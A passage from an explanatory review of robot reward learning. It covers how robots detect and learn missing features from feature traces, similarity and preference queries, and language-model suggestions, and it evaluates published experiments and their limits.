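3. If β is below ε, the robot pauses and asks for N feature traces.
4. It trains a small neural network on the traces. The network takes a state and returns one number, which is the new feature.
5. It adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero.
6. It goes back to the original push, uses it to update the weights, and plans a new path.

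The robot needs the push again in the last step because the traces show only how to measure closeness to the laptop. The push shows whether the person wants more or less closeness, and how much it matters compared with the cup's height.

Suppose the new feature is highest above the laptop, and its total is 6.2 on the planned path and 3.7 on the corrected path she pushed the arm onto. With a step size α of 0.1, its weight moves from zero to 0.1 × (3.7 − 6.2) = −0.25. The robot now loses reward for being near the laptop, so the corrected path scores 0.625 more than the planned one on this feature. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which is the new feature once she has taught it.

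In the 2022 paper by Bobu and colleagues, the robot measures 100 times a second how far the push moves the arm, and estimates β from the first of these measurements. They set ε to 0.1 without much tuning. After the teaching, they put the arm back where it was before the first trace, and the robot continues from there.

### How the network learns from a trace

With a trace, the person only has to put states in order. They could in principle give the robot a number for each state instead, such as 0.7 for a hand 10 cm from the laptop. But the robot would need a great many of these numbers, and people are unreliable at putting exact figures on what they want.

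Training turns each trace into pairs of states. In every pair, the earlier state, s, should have a feature value at least as high as the later one, s′. The network's values give a probability that s is the higher of the two:

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the noisily rational model for a choice between two options, except that it compares the feature values of two states instead of the rewards of two trajectories. It allows for small mistakes, such as the person briefly moving back towards the laptop.

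The penalty for each pair is −log P. If the network gives the earlier state a value of 2 and the later one a value of 0, P is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If the values are swapped, the penalty is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of these penalties.

Training only on the order of states within each trace could leave the traces on different scales. The network's values might fall from 10 to 8 along one trace and from 3 to 0 along another, so that a hand on top of the laptop scored 10 or 3 depending on the trace. The training data therefore also pairs the starts of two traces with each other, and likewise their ends. The network should give both states in such a pair the same value. In the 2022 version, the penalty for each of these pairs is −log P(s above s′) − log P(s′ above s). It is lowest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal, and rises to 2.25 when they differ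 by 2.

A few traces produce many pairs. Traces in the 2021 paper average 39 states, and 39 states form 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs.

| Pair | Number from 10 traces of 39 states | Training favours |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier and a later state in one trace | 10 × 741 = 7,410 | A higher value for the earlier state |
| The starts of two traces | 45 | Equal values |
| The ends of two traces | 45 | Equal values |
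| Total | 7,500 | |

(The 2022 paper gives 31 states per trace, which would make 4,740 pairs.) The 7,500 pairs come from only 390 states, and neighbouring states are nearly identical, so the pairs hold far less information than 7,500 separate answers from a person would. There are also so few matched pairs that they can have little effect on training. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues include each matched pair in the data five times and multiply its penalty by 10, so that 90 pairs weigh as much as 4,500.

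The traces give little information about how fast a feature should fall. A feature that loses half its value in the first centimetre orders the states of a trace the same way as one that falls evenly over 30 cm. The difference matters once the robot has to trade distance to the laptop against the height of the cup. How the network spaces the values depends on the training and on which states the person's movement passed through, so the experiments had to test the shape of the learned features as well as their order.

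By default, the method assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. If that is awkward, the person can give percentages, for example that a trace starts only 30% of the way up the scale. Traces can also teach some preferences that aren't simply "more" or "less". Someone who likes the cup 30 cm from the laptop could teach the robot a feature that measures how far the cup is from that preferred distance. Some of her traces would start on top of the laptop and move out to 30 cm, and others would start at the far end of the table and move in.

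### Six features taught by an expert

Bobu and colleagues first checked what the robot could learn from someone who knew how the algorithm worked. This expert guided a real arm with seven joints and taught it six features:

- the height of the hand above the table
- the tilt of the cup
- closeness to a laptop, measured horizontally and zero beyond 30 cm
- the same feature, tested with the laptop in a place that no training trace had used
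- closeness to a person, reaching further in front of her than at her sides
- closeness to either of two objects, with a smaller penalty for passing between them

The expert gave 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and for the two objects. For each number of traces up to 10, the researchers trained the network ten times on different subsets. They compared its output with the true feature at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

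The learned features were much more accurate than untrained networks (F(1,113) = 372.0, p < 0.0001). Untrained networks are a weak baseline, but plots also showed that the learned features closely matched the true ones in most cases. Errors fell as the number of traces grew, and four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features. The feature for two objects was the least accurate. With 10 traces, the network had learned its general shape but not the details.

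The researchers helped the network achieve these results by choosing its inputs. The full input had 36 numbers, 27 for positions and nine for the hand's orientation. When the researchers trained the network on all of them, it often picked up accidental patterns. For instance, the elbow and wrist also move as the hand moves away from the laptop, so the network may tie the feature to the elbow. The main experiments avoided some of these patterns by giving the network only the positions or only the orientation, whichever suited the feature.

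A robot in someone's home wouldn't know which half of the input to use. The researchers let it choose by training a network on each half with some of the traces and testing both networks on the rest. It chose correctly about 85% of the time. This repaired the features that the full input had harmed most, closeness to the person and to the moved laptop, but made the results more variable, because a wrong choice ruined the feature. They also suggest the robot could ask the person whether she means position or orientation. Using fewer position inputs also helped. With nine coordinates instead of 27, the network learned the details of the feature for two objects.

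Ngui and colleagues extend FERL with traces in which the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same. If she slides the laptop away from the robot's hand, the robot can't attribute the change to its elbow, because only the laptop has moved.

### Comparison with learning from the raw state

The obvious alternative to feature traces is to ask for demonstrations of the whole task and learn a reward from the raw state. Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a standard method of this kind, a neural-network version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method fits a reward that makes the demonstrations likely under the noisily rational model with β fixed at 1. Each training step raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of paths that have high reward under the current estimate.

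In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked one. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop, height above the table or closeness to the person. One known feature, the tilt of the cup, didn't affect the true reward and tested whether the methods would ignore it. The other known feature and the missing one counted equally toward that reward.

The researchers tried to make the comparison fair. They gave the demonstration learner the two known features as well as the coordinates. An expert recorded demonstrations with varied starts and goals, some of which concentrated on the missing feature. Ten demonstrations contained 610 states on average, compared with 390 for ten traces. In addition to the traces, FERL needed a push to set the weight of the new feature.

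FERL's reward was closer to the true one than the other method's in all three tasks and with any amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL's error kept shrinking as traces were added, while the other method did not improve consistently with more demonstrations. With 10 demonstrations, the other method's results also depended much more on which demonstrations it received (p = 0.025).

The researchers also tested how well the robot would behave under each learned reward. They had it plan paths for 100 random pairs of start and goal, and scored the paths by the true reward. FERL again did better (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001), but the effect was much smaller. By a standard calculation from the F values, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the variation in reward error that the other factors leave unexplained, but only about 2% of that variation in behaviour. This is probably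 because many of the reward errors are in states that a sensible path never enters. Someone who wants a robot to do only this task in this room therefore has less to gain from FERL than the first result suggests. FERL's advantage should matter more when the robot has to work in parts of the space that no demonstration covered.

Bobu and colleagues give three reasons for the advantage. First, the robot has to learn both what matters and how to trade it off from a demonstration, while traces let it learn what matters separately. Second, good demonstrations avoid the area above the laptop, so they provide little information about how bad that area is, whereas traces start there. Third, each trace ranks its states, while a demonstration only indicates that the path as a whole was good.

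The repeated runs for each task drew on the same 20 traces and the same 20 demonstrations. The large F values are therefore evidence that the result holds for different subsets of an expert's data, not for people in general.

### People who were new to the method

To find out whether others could teach features, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people from their campus. Because of the pandemic, participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of working with the real one. They watched a video, read a manual and practised on a feature for distance to a person. After 10 practice traces, they saw what the robot had learned and where their traces had fallen short. They then gave 10 traces for each of three features: the table, the laptop and closeness to a person.

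The researchers compared the participants' features with untrained networks and with features learned from the researchers' own expert traces in the same simulator. The type of teacher made a clear difference (F(2,103) = 132.8, p < 0.0001). The participants' features were far better than the untrained networks, and their errors did not differ significantly from those of the expert features (p = 0.0964).

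The study supports the claim that people with a few minutes of practice can get most of the way from a useless feature to an expert's. That p-value doesn't show that the participants taught as well as the experts, because with 12 people a moderate difference can easily miss significance. Bobu and colleagues themselves expect some loss of quality.

The participants' features were also good enough to improve the reward. The researchers combined each feature with expert pushes to learn a reward, then compared it with one learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. The FERL reward had lower error (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001), even though its features came from novices using a mouse.

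In the questionnaire, people said they had a good idea of which traces to give, and several said the mouse made them hard to give. Those who taught better than average on all three features were more certain, before they saw any results, that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001). Asking the person how sure she is might therefore be an easy way to spot a badly taught feature, although 12 people provide only weak evidence for this.

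The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study left out the hardest part of the job, identifying the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues think it fair to assume that a person at home who has just pushed the robot's arm knows what she was correcting, but they didn't test this. She would also have to think of that feature as a quantity with a high end and a low end. Participants were mostly men aged 18 to 30, and all or nearly all of them (the paper states both) had a technical background, which may have made thinking this way easier for them.

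Some preferences would be hard to trace even for an expert. A person who feels uncomfortable when the robot reaches past her may not know how the arm should move to make her less uncomfortable. A strict limit, such as never crossing the edge of the table, has no gradual slope to move along. Slowing down near fragile things is also awkward to show, and the network in these experiments couldn't have learned it because its inputs contained positions and orientations but no speeds.

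### Teaching the features before the reward

So far the robot has had some features and lacked one, but Bobu and colleagues' 2022 paper also considers a robot that starts with none. The person teaches every feature with traces, one at a time, then gives a few demonstrations, and the robot learns the weights from them. The robot doesn't have to detect that a feature is missing, because the person decides what to teach before it does anything.

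The researchers used three tasks. The true reward depended on the table in one task, on the table and the laptop in another, and on the table, the laptop and closeness to the person in the third. FERL received up to 10 traces for each feature, plus one, two or three demonstrations. The raw-state method received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, which contained more states in total than FERL's data.

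With an expert as the teacher, FERL's reward was again more accurate (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001), mainly because of the tasks with two or three features. When only the table mattered, the raw-state method eventually learned a good reward and planned paths that were just as good. Path quality didn't differ significantly over all three tasks, but FERL's paths were better in the two harder ones (F(1,397) = 5.75). The published p-value for that result is 0.0097, though the F value should give about 0.017.

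With the features that the 12 participants had taught in the simulator, FERL was no longer reliably better than the raw-state method. A robot with one noisy feature and one or two exact ones can still learn a useful reward, but here every feature was noisy.

Bobu and colleagues advise caution about this result, because the raw-state method had expert demonstrations from a real arm, while FERL had novices' traces from a simulator. That is reasonable, but FERL worked despite the same disadvantage when only one feature was missing. Their results suggest that it is better to start with some features that engineers have built and checked, and have the user add what those don't cover, than to let users teach a robot everything from scratch.

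### Detection and teaching as one system

FERL depends on the robot noticing that a feature is missing and on the person being able to teach that feature. Bobu and colleagues don't report testing the two together in either paper. They implemented the check on β, but give no figures for how often β fell below 0.1, how often it did so for a push that the known features could explain, or how many missing features the check failed to detect. In the user study, no push triggered the request for traces. The participants never pushed the robot to correct it, and an expert gave the pushes that set the weights.

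The evidence for detection therefore comes from the 2020 study of β, while the evidence for teaching comes from experiments in which the researchers already knew what was missing. Each is fairly good, but the performance of the whole system depends on how the two steps work together, especially when the robot wrongly concludes that a feature is missing. A person asked to give 10 traces of a feature she never had in mind might refuse, or she might give traces of whatever seems closest.

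The starting weight of zero offers little protection in that case, because the robot applies the original push to the new feature as soon as training ends, without estimating β again. A clumsy push that a more cautious robot would have discounted can thus give weight to a feature nobody wanted.

Bobu and colleagues recognise that the robot needs a way to accept or reject what it has learned, but leave this for future work. They suggest estimating β again with the new feature included, to see whether the push now makes sense. If the robot calculates a single β for all its features together, adding a feature never lowers it and usually raises it, even if the feature is useless. Calculating β for the new feature alone would be more informative, because that β is high only if the push was an efficient way of changing the feature.

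Their other suggestion is to show the person the feature, or some movements that result from it, and let her decide. This would also help after a false alarm, since she could see the new behaviour and reject it. Participants in the user study saw plots of what the robot had learned but could not reject a feature.

### Keeping the list from growing without end

A robot can ask for a feature it doesn't need even when the person makes no mistake. Suppose someone teaches the laptop feature while her laptop is at the left end of the table. The network's inputs include the laptop's coordinates, but these never changed during training, so the network learned a feature for the left end of the table instead. When she moves the laptop to the right and pushes the arm away from it, no known feature changes, and β is low. FERL then asks for 10 more traces and adds a second laptop feature. If she moves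 the laptop again, it may add a third.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Feature Representations Under Distribution Shifts*, the published version of their paper on diagnosing and augmenting features, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) warn that a list growing this way leads to accidental correlations and later mistakes in learning. A longer list also makes the robot less likely to notice when a feature is missing.

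The expert in the FERL experiments dealt with moved laptops by giving traces with the laptop in several places, which took a larger set of traces. Lourenço and colleagues instead let the robot work out whether it already has the feature. When β is low and an object has moved since training, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It calculates how far the object has moved.
2. It shifts both the planned and the corrected path by the same distance in the opposite direction, so that they pass the object's old position in the way the real paths pass its new one.
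3. For each known feature, it estimates β again on the shifted paths.
4. If β is now high for some feature, the robot concludes that the feature belongs to the object, and moves the feature to the object's new position. It then uses the original push to update the weights.
5. If β stays low for every feature, the robot concludes that one is missing and asks the person to teach it, as in FERL.

They illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that has one learned feature for a laptop and one for a vase. The laptop has moved, and a person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position.

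| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Planned path, shifted | Corrected path, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0 | 0 | 20.13 | 18.6 |
| Vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the real scene, both totals are zero before and after the push, so neither feature can explain it. On the shifted paths, the push lowers the laptop total by 1.53. The person's push is the smallest one with that effect, so none of her effort looks wasted and β is high for the laptop feature. The vase total doesn't change, and keeping it the same would have required no push at all, so all her effort looks wasted and β is low for the vase feature. The robot therefore attaches the laptop feature to the laptop and doesn't have to ask her for anything.

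The same idea covers some new objects. If a phone appears on the table, the robot can test whether the laptop feature, shifted to the phone's position, explains a push near the phone. If it does, the robot adds a copy of the feature for the phone. The list of features still grows, but the person doesn't have to teach the copy.

Lourenço and colleagues present a worked example more than an experiment. They use two objects and two features, report no study with users, and don't count how often the diagnosis was right. They describe what the robot should do when a feature is missing, but show no such case. The robot also needs to know which object moved. If it doesn't know, they propose trying the shift for each object in turn, which makes a wrong explanation more likely to fit by chance.

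The test can be wrong even when the robot knows what moved. Suppose the laptop now stands next to a person, and she pushes the arm away because it came too close to her. On the shifted paths, her push looks like an efficient way to avoid the laptop, so the robot attaches its old feature to the laptop and never asks about distance from her body. The attachment is correct, so the mistake is hard to notice until she sits somewhere else.

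The method removes one source of needless features, which is objects that have moved. It assumes that the robot learned a feature correctly in the place where the person taught it. Lourenço and colleagues leave to future work the case where the robot learned a feature wrongly from too little data. The method also does not address false alarms from careless pushes.

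## Other questions that give the robot new features

To teach a feature with traces, a person has to know which quantity is missing and how to move the robot's arm from a position where that quantity is high to one where it is low. She may not know either. For example, she may recognise a "safe" route for her coffee when she sees one but be unable to say what makes it safe.

Researchers have tried several questions that are easier for the person to answer. Only some of them require her to have a name for the missing feature. A language model can also suggest features before the robot asks her anything.

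### Asking whether an example is "safe"

*Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2009), an early formal treatment from research on recommending products, describes a system that helps someone choose a car. The catalogue lists attributes such as engine size and fuel economy, but the user cares about safety, which isn't listed. The system can't just add an entry for safety, because a parent with small children and a fan of fast cars mean different things by it.

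The system treats "safe" as an unknown yes-or-no function, c, of the attributes in the catalogue. It learns about c by asking whether she considers a particular car safe. The value of car x to her is

u(x; c) = r(x) + p·c(x)

Here r(x) is the value of the car's listed attributes, and p is a bonus she gets if the car is safe by her definition. The system has access to r and p but not c.

After each answer, the system keeps every definition of "safe" that fits her answers so far. It only has to recommend a good car, so it doesn't need to settle on one definition. Under any one definition, the *regret* of a recommendation is the value she loses compared with the best car available. Using the *minimax regret* rule, the system finds each car's largest possible regret under the remaining definitions and recommends the car for which this number is smallest.

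In this invented example, p is 4 and three definitions remain: side airbags, stability control, or both together.

| Car | Side airbags | Stability control | r | Regret if "safe" means airbags | Regret if it means stability control | Regret if it means both | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | yes | no | 8 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | no | yes | 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
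| D | yes | yes | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The system would recommend A, which is at most 2 worse than the best choice. The gap is 2 if "safe" means side airbags, because B is then worth 12. To choose a question, Boutilier and colleagues look at the recommended car and the car that would cause the most regret. No remaining definition makes A safe, so the system asks about B.

If the user says yes, B is the best car and the system can stop. If she says no, the largest regret of A falls to 1, and the system asks about C. If the system had asked about C first and she had said no, the largest regret would have stayed at 2. Asking about D wouldn't help, since D is safe under all three definitions. If p were 2 or less, A would be at least as good as any other car whatever "safe" means, so the system wouldn't need to ask anything.

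Boutilier and colleagues tested the method with simulated users and 30 yes-or-no attributes. Each definition of the concept required certain attributes and ruled out others. The system needed about five questions to cut the largest regret by a fixed proportion when the bonus was 5% of the highest possible reward, and about 25 when it was 50%. A method adapted from standard concept learning, which does not account for the value of the products, needed from nearly 30 to more than 60 questions.

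Having the user name one safe car at the start helped a great deal. The largest regret then began at 15 instead of above 35, and the standard method reduced it to zero in ten questions. Without an example, that method needed 100 questions to reduce it to 5.

A system rarely knows how much someone values everything else. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (2010), Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani do not assume it does, and let the system also ask which of two cars the user prefers. If she picks B over A, the system may not be able to tell whether she chose it for its safety or for one of its listed attributes. It therefore keeps every combination of weights and definition of safety that fits her answers, and applies minimax regret to all of them.

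The system chooses the type of question by splitting the regret into two parts. In the worst case for A, car B gains 4 from safety and loses 2 on the listed attributes. Safety contributes more, so the system asks her whether B is safe rather than which car she prefers.

With 20 attributes and about 2,100 possible products, this strategy halved the largest regret in around 12 questions. The simulated users' actual loss fell faster, to about 3% of the initial regret after ten questions, and the system found the best product after an average of about 35 questions.

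A robot could ask about routes in the same way, and unlike the teaching-risk rule, the 2010 method doesn't require anyone to know the true weights. But the concept must depend only on attributes the system already records. Boutilier and colleagues accept that a system could in principle manage with those attributes alone, and they exclude features, such as visual appeal, that it can't define from them. So "safe" adds a term to the reward formula, like the square of the laptop distance, but not a new measurement. The methods also treat every answer as correct, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the user's real definition. Neither paper tested them on people.

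*Coactive Critiquing* lets users add features more directly, by criticising the options the system proposes. A person could tell a robot that the cup is too close to her, but the robot would still need a way to calculate that distance.

### Labelling scenes for a robot that sees through a camera

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, address that problem for concepts such as "near", "upright" and "in front of". Their robot sees each object through a depth camera, as a cloud of points. A neural network can learn a concept directly from these clouds, but it needs thousands of labelled scenes. The researchers reduce the person's share of the work by dividing the learning into two steps:

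1. The person labels scenes in a simulator with 1 if they show the concept and 0 if they don't. A small network learns the concept from the exact positions, orientations and sizes of the objects, which the simulator records.
2. The small network labels 80,000 more simulated scenes. A larger network learns from these to recognise the concept in point clouds.

The person can arrange a scene that shows the concept instead of labelling one. The robot can also ask what the concept depends on, for example whether the size of the objects matters. If it doesn't, the small network can ignore size. Asking three such questions sped up learning for all nine concepts in the experiments.

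Random scenes make poor questions because few of them show the concept. Seven of the nine concepts averaged only eight positive scenes for every 100 negative ones. The robot therefore mixed random scenes with scenes the small network was least sure about and altered copies of examples with the rarer label.

After 500 labels, the larger network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most concepts. Networks that learned from point clouds alone did no better than chance on six of the nine concepts. An expert could label 100 scenes in two minutes, so 500 labels take about ten minutes. Arranging a scene took five times as long as labeling one.

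The robot also used the learned concepts to decide where to put an object, which worked more than half the time in simulation. Placement is a harder test than classification because a search for the highest value of a feature will also find scenes where the network overestimates that value.

Bobu and colleagues generated all the labels from formulas. Flipping 1% to 10% of the labels at random did little harm, but they caution that people's errors may not be random. The person must also be able to recognise the concept, and the simulator must record whatever the concept depends on. For example, a person could teach "upright" this way, but not "fragile" if the simulator has no information about materials.

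### Finding an extra feature in preference queries

If the person has no name for the missing feature, the robot can look for it in her answers to ordinary preference queries. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, did this with a simulated car that drives near another car as it changes lanes. The reward had four hand-designed features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. A small neural network calculated a fifth from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car.

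They asked 15 licensed drivers to choose between two trajectories 100 times. They then trained the network and all five weights together, so that the total reward predicted each person's choices. For 14 of the 15, the extra feature improved predictions on 75 new queries by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four original features already predicted best.

The best trajectory was almost the same for nearly everyone with the original features alone, but it varied more from driver to driver when the fifth feature was added. The trajectories with the fifth feature all stayed on the road and avoided collisions, except for the one driver for whom training failed.

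It's less clear how much of this improvement came from adding an aspect of driving that the original features lacked. The learned features generally mixed speed, heading and distance to the other car, which the original features already covered in some form. For one driver, the new feature peaked sharply when the car was heading straight ahead, while the original heading feature changed gradually. So part of the improvement may have come from better representing how an existing feature varies.

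The network's inputs also limited what it could learn. The same driver's feature was highest just to the left of the other car, but it couldn't distinguish being ahead from being behind because the network received only the distance. When the researchers added an input that depended on the cars' relative position and speed, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be ahead.

The system's method of choosing queries was a further limitation, because every trajectory it showed was the best one for some weighting of the original four features. It never deliberately showed two trajectories that matched on those features but differed in another way, like the path over the person's lap and the one on the far side of the table. Katz and colleagues suggest alternating between learning features and choosing queries, which would let each new feature influence the next queries.

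### Asking which movements are similar

Similarity questions, like feature traces, are meant to teach the robot which features matter to a person, separately from how she trades them off. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. If two stay low over the table and far from the laptop, she should pick those, even if the arm moves quite differently in each.

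The robot trains a network that turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, φ, which serve as its features. The two trajectories she picked, P₁ and P₂, should end up close together, and the remaining one, N, should end up further away. The penalty for one answer is

max(‖φ(P₁) − φ(P₂)‖² − ‖φ(P₁) − φ(N)‖² + m, 0)

plus the same expression with P₁ and P₂ swapped. The margin m sets how much further away N has to be.

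Suppose the network has one output and places P₁ at 0, P₂ at 2 and N at 3, with m = 1. The first term is zero, because 4 − 9 + 1 is negative. The second is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, because P₂ is closer to N than to P₁. If training moves P₂ to 0.5, both terms become zero.

Asking a person which two of three paths are most similar can reveal an aspect that the robot's known features miss. For example, three paths may have the same height and distance from the laptop, but two run along the far side of the table and one passes over the person's lap. If she says the two on the far side are the most similar, the robot's network has to learn a difference between those and the third. Her answer doesn't show which kind of path she prefers, so the robot then asks preference queries and learns a reward on top of the new features. It can reuse the features when her preferences change or when someone else uses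 the robot.

Bobu and colleagues simulated a robot arm with four relevant features and 2,037 numbers describing each trajectory. With 1,000 answers, their method recovered the four features and predicted new preferences better than the alternatives they tested, including learning features from preference queries. With 100 answers, it did no better than random. When they first trained the network without human input, the method did better with 100 answers, but it only matched that pre-training alone.

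Features learned from preference queries often did worse than an untrained network. This seems to contradict the driving study, but Katz and colleagues started with four sensible features and gave their network only four inputs, while this network had to find every feature among thousands of numbers.

The method also worked with real people, though less well. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference queries about a simulated arm, and the researchers trained one network on all 1,000 similarity answers. The network's outputs predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network's did (p < 0.0001). Rewards built on the trained network's outputs also predicted people's preferences better (p = 0.025).

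Only two features mattered in this study, height above the table and distance to the laptop, and the researchers described both to the participants in advance. The study therefore doesn't show that similarity questions can uncover a feature nobody has thought of. Some participants had trouble weighing the two features against each other, for example when one pair of paths matched in height and another in laptop distance. Others judged the same movements differently depending on the camera angle.

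A thousand questions are too many for one household, but many people can share the work. When the researchers trained the network on nine participants' similarity answers, its features predicted the tenth participant's preferences better than an untrained network did (p = 0.043). This depends on people caring about the same things. If only one person minds the cup passing over her sketchbook, everyone else's answers will train the network to ignore it.

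### Letting a language model suggest the feature

A language model is another source of knowledge about what people usually care about. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use one to suggest features while a robot learns from demonstrations. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a single feature, distance to the goal, and repeats these steps:

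1. The robot fits weights for its current features to the person's demonstrations, and plans the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
2. It compares this trajectory with one of her demonstrations. If they are close enough, it stops.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives both trajectories, a description of the task and a description of the scene. It names the feature most likely to explain the difference.
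4. The language model writes code that calculates the feature from the raw state, and the robot adds the feature to its list.

If the robot plans a straight path over the laptop and the person's demonstration goes around it, the language model can propose distance to the laptop as a feature. The robot then learns from the demonstrations how much that distance matters. The person never has to name the feature or answer a question about it.

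Peng and colleagues compared this with asking the language model to list all the relevant features at once, using only the descriptions, and with learning from the raw state. The language model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The table gives their results for a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup to new goals. A score of 1 means the robot's path was as good as the best one under the true reward, and 0 means it was as bad as the worst.

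| What the person cares about | One feature at a time (ALGAE) | All features at once | Raw state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Distance to the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

ALGAE's advantage is clear for the laptop but not for distance to the person, where its score had a standard error of 0.12 over three runs. When the researchers moved the person instead of the goal, ALGAE scored 0.53 and the full list scored 0.50. In three simpler navigation tasks, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00, and the full list scored between 0.77 and 0.90.

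These experiments don't test whether a robot can tell that a feature is missing. To decide when to stop, ALGAE compared the two trajectories using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues say that ideally the person would judge whether the robot is doing what she wants. She could answer easily, but she might say no because the robot learned from a clumsy demonstration, and the language model would then look for a feature to explain her mistake.

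Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, let the language model refer the question to the person. Their method, PLGA, searches for two demonstrations of the same instruction that differ in a way the instruction doesn't explain. For example, someone throwing away a can might take a different path when a laptop or a drill is in the room. The language model, GPT-4, suggests hidden preferences that could explain the change, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability.

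If one suggestion is much more probable than the others, the robot adopts it. Otherwise, it asks the person to describe her preference in words. PLGA uses the preference to choose which objects in the camera image the robot should pay attention to, rather than to add a term to a reward, and the robot then learns to imitate the demonstrations. Peng and colleagues report that PLGA captured people's preferences in simulations and in a user study, and they demonstrated it on a mobile robot.

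### Does a long list of suggestions solve the problem?

A designer could ask a language model for hundreds of candidate features and give the robot all of them. This would help with many ordinary omissions. For example, most people don't want hot coffee above a laptop or a lap, and a language model can suggest features for this without taking up anyone's time. The full list did better than the raw state in every task in the ALGAE experiments. Simulations by Milli and colleagues also suggest that unnecessary features do less harm than missing ones, at least when the person gives plenty of input.

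However, the full list scored only 0.51 to 0.58 in the arm tasks with new goals, even though those preferences were easy to guess. The scores don't show whether the language model left out the right feature or included others that fitted the demonstrations by chance. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and a newer one would probably produce better lists, but that would help only if the right feature was missing.

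A longer list also makes it harder to notice what is still missing, because the robot has more ways to fit the person's input by accident. Personal preferences are the most likely to be missing. In the PLGA paper's example, the robot is told to pick up "my favorite object". The language model can't determine which object that is, so its probabilities should be spread out, and the robot should ask.

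But this safeguard works only if the language model gives no explanation a high probability. Suppose someone keeps the robot away from an old drill because it belonged to her father. The model might give a probability of 90% to a plausible explanation, that she wants the robot to avoid electronics. The robot would adopt that explanation without asking, and would also avoid her phone and radio. The probabilities describe what people in general might mean, so a wrong explanation can get a high probability when someone's reasons are unusual.

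Other preferences are hard to put into words or code. A person who can't trace what bothers her when the arm reaches past her probably can't describe it either. A language model can easily suggest "fragility", but it can't write code to measure fragility if the state doesn't record materials.

A long list of candidate features probably removes much of the problem for common preferences that depend on things the robot measures. For personal or hard-to-name preferences, it mostly moves the problem elsewhere, and it can weaken the warning sign. It would be safer to use the list as a source of questions. Before giving a candidate feature any weight, the robot could show the person two paths that differ mainly in that feature and ask which she prefers. This would filter out bad suggestions, but it wouldn't find a feature that no one had suggested. Similarity questions and preference queries can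 help with those because nobody has to name the feature first, but they need far more answers.

### The questions compared

| Question | Effort for the person | Kind of feature it can teach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this example "safe"? | A yes or no each time, for roughly 5 to 35 questions in the simulations | A personal concept that depends on attributes the system already records | Simulated users only |
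| Does this scene show the concept? | About 500 labels, or ten minutes for an expert | A named property or relation of objects that a simulator can represent | Simulated labels; the robot used the learned concepts on a real arm |
| Which trajectory do you prefer? | 100 choices per person | One unnamed feature, calculated from inputs the designer selects | 15 drivers with a simulated car; better predictions for 14 |
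| Which two of these three are similar? | 100 answers from each of ten people | Several unnamed features that people share | Simulations, and ten people with a simulated arm; a smaller effect with people |
| What explains the difference between these two trajectories? (to a language model) | A few demonstrations and a description of the task | A common feature that the model can name and write code for | Simulated navigation and arm tasks; mobile robot |
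| What is your preference here? (only if the language model is unsure) | An answer in words | A personal preference that she can describe and the robot can link to objects it sees | Simulations, a user study and a mobile robot |

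## When the robot has the feature but was not properly taught it

Feature traces and similarity questions are meant for a robot that lacks a feature, but a robot can make the same mistakes with a feature it already has. Suppose it can measure the cup's distance from a person's body. The person demonstrates the coffee task ten times, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and away from the laptop, so its distance from her varies. The robot infers that she doesn't care about this distance and later carries hot coffee over her lap.

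Distance from her body is then an *underspecified feature*. The robot has it and she cares about it, but her teaching didn't make clear how much it counts.

| Kind of feature | Does the robot have it? | Does she care about it? | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No | Yes | A new feature |
| Underspecified | Yes | Yes | Better evidence about the weight |
| Irrelevant | Yes | No | A weight of zero |

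Teaching can leave a feature unclear for several reasons. A person guiding a robot arm can't watch everything at once, and some features are physically hard to control. The scene can also cause this, for example if an object always stands at the edge of the table, where the arm never comes near it.

### Not caring and not attending look the same

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues replace the single β with a separate one for each feature:

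P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …)

Here θ₁ is how much the person cares about feature 1, and β₁ is how reliably she attends to it while demonstrating. The formula contains only their product, so the robot can't use demonstrations to distinguish θ₁ from β₁.

In the earlier example with four trajectories, trajectory A keeps the cup away from the laptop but carries it high, while B keeps it low but passes close to the laptop.

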